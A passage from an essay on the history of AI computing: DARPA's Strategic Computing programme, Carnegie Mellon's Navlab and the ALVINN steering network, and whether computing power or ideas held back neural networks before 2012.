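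DARPA could not settle on a way to manage the programme. Kahn wanted to support promising research and see what it made possible, while Robert Cooper, the agency's director, wanted applications that would pull the research along. Both left in 1985, and their successors kept changing the plan while Congress cut the budget. After 1987 the programme turned increasingly to supercomputers for science, and so did Thinking Machines.

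These failures make Strategic Computing a weaker test of the "compute alone" claim than one might expect from its budget. For most of the decade, the AI programs that were supposed to need the new computers ran without them. Martin Marietta, for example, received Warp, a fast parallel computer that the programme had paid Carnegie Mellon to develop, only in the summer of 1987, a few months before DARPA stopped developing the vehicle.

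### A small network at the wheel

Carnegie Mellon's own vehicle, Navlab, began as a converted van in 1986. A later version, based on an army truck, drove at up to 62 miles an hour, five times the Autonomous Land Vehicle's top speed. It used neural networks, which the planners of Strategic Computing had largely ignored.

Dean Pomerleau, a graduate student there, built the best known of these networks, ALVINN, in the late 1980s. A camera picture, shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, went to a single layer of four or five hidden units, and 30 output units represented steering directions from sharp left to sharp right. The network learned from pictures taken while a person drove, with the person's steering as the right answer and no programmed description of a road. A few minutes of driving were enough to train it.

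The network needed remarkably little calculation. With five hidden units it had

960 × 5 + 5 × 30 = 4,950 weights,

or about 10,000 FLOP for each picture. At 15 pictures a second this comes to 150,000 FLOP/s, less than the SUN-4/260 workstation managed in the zip-code run. DARPA had thought that a self-driving vehicle would need at least 10 billion instructions a second.

For the narrow job of staying on a road, then, the missing input was an idea, which helped far more than a thousandfold increase in speed would have. The comparison overstates ALVINN's advantage, because DARPA's estimate was for a vehicle that could also recognise obstacles and landmarks, while ALVINN only steered and needed new training for each type of road. A network that could also tell a shadow from a ditch, or a child from a dustbin, would have needed far more varied training pictures, and its training would have been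 closer to AlexNet's.

Chips made specially for neural networks did not change this. The Bell Labs chip ran character-reading networks that were already small enough for ordinary computers. Running them faster was useful to a bank or a post office, but it did not help anyone train a network a million times larger.

### What a failure below the threshold can show

Kahn's forecast was about hand-written programs, and later computers have tested it better than his own programme could. A four-core desktop processor of 2012 ran at about 0.2 trillion FLOP/s, some twenty times the speed that Strategic Computing had aimed for. Yet the best system that relied on hand-designed features still had an error of 26.2% in that year's ImageNet contest. Such systems were useful but far from seeing like a person, so these methods had not produced the promised result in vision even though computers had passed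 the stated threshold.

The Connection Machine's record with neural networks doesn't settle whether computing power was the binding constraint, because the machine was far slower than the hardware on which they later succeeded. But nobody could have known this in 1994, and a sponsor then had no good reason to believe a promise that another thousandfold increase in speed would be enough.

Two results could have refuted the view that neural networks mainly lacked compute. If a large network trained with as much computation as AlexNet, plenty of labelled photographs and the methods of 2012 had still lost to hand-designed programs, the method would have been at fault. Matching AlexNet with a few days of training on a CM-2 would have shown that better ideas were enough. The savings that Hernandez and Brown measured go part of the way towards the second result, since they would cut AlexNet's training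 time on a CM-2 from 35 years to about ten months.

Researchers in the 1980s could have run a cheaper test. A quarter of the full Connection Machine, with 16,384 processors, could run by itself, so they could have trained networks of several sizes on a quarter, a half and the whole machine for the same number of hours, and plotted the error rate against the amount of calculation. If the error had stopped falling while there were still plenty of new examples to learn from, more computing power would probably not have helped. If it had kept falling, they would have had a reason to ask for a larger machine, as chess programmers did. Hillis does not mention anyone trying this, and with only a few thousand labelled digits to learn from, the error would probably have stopped falling for lack of data before the test could settle the question.
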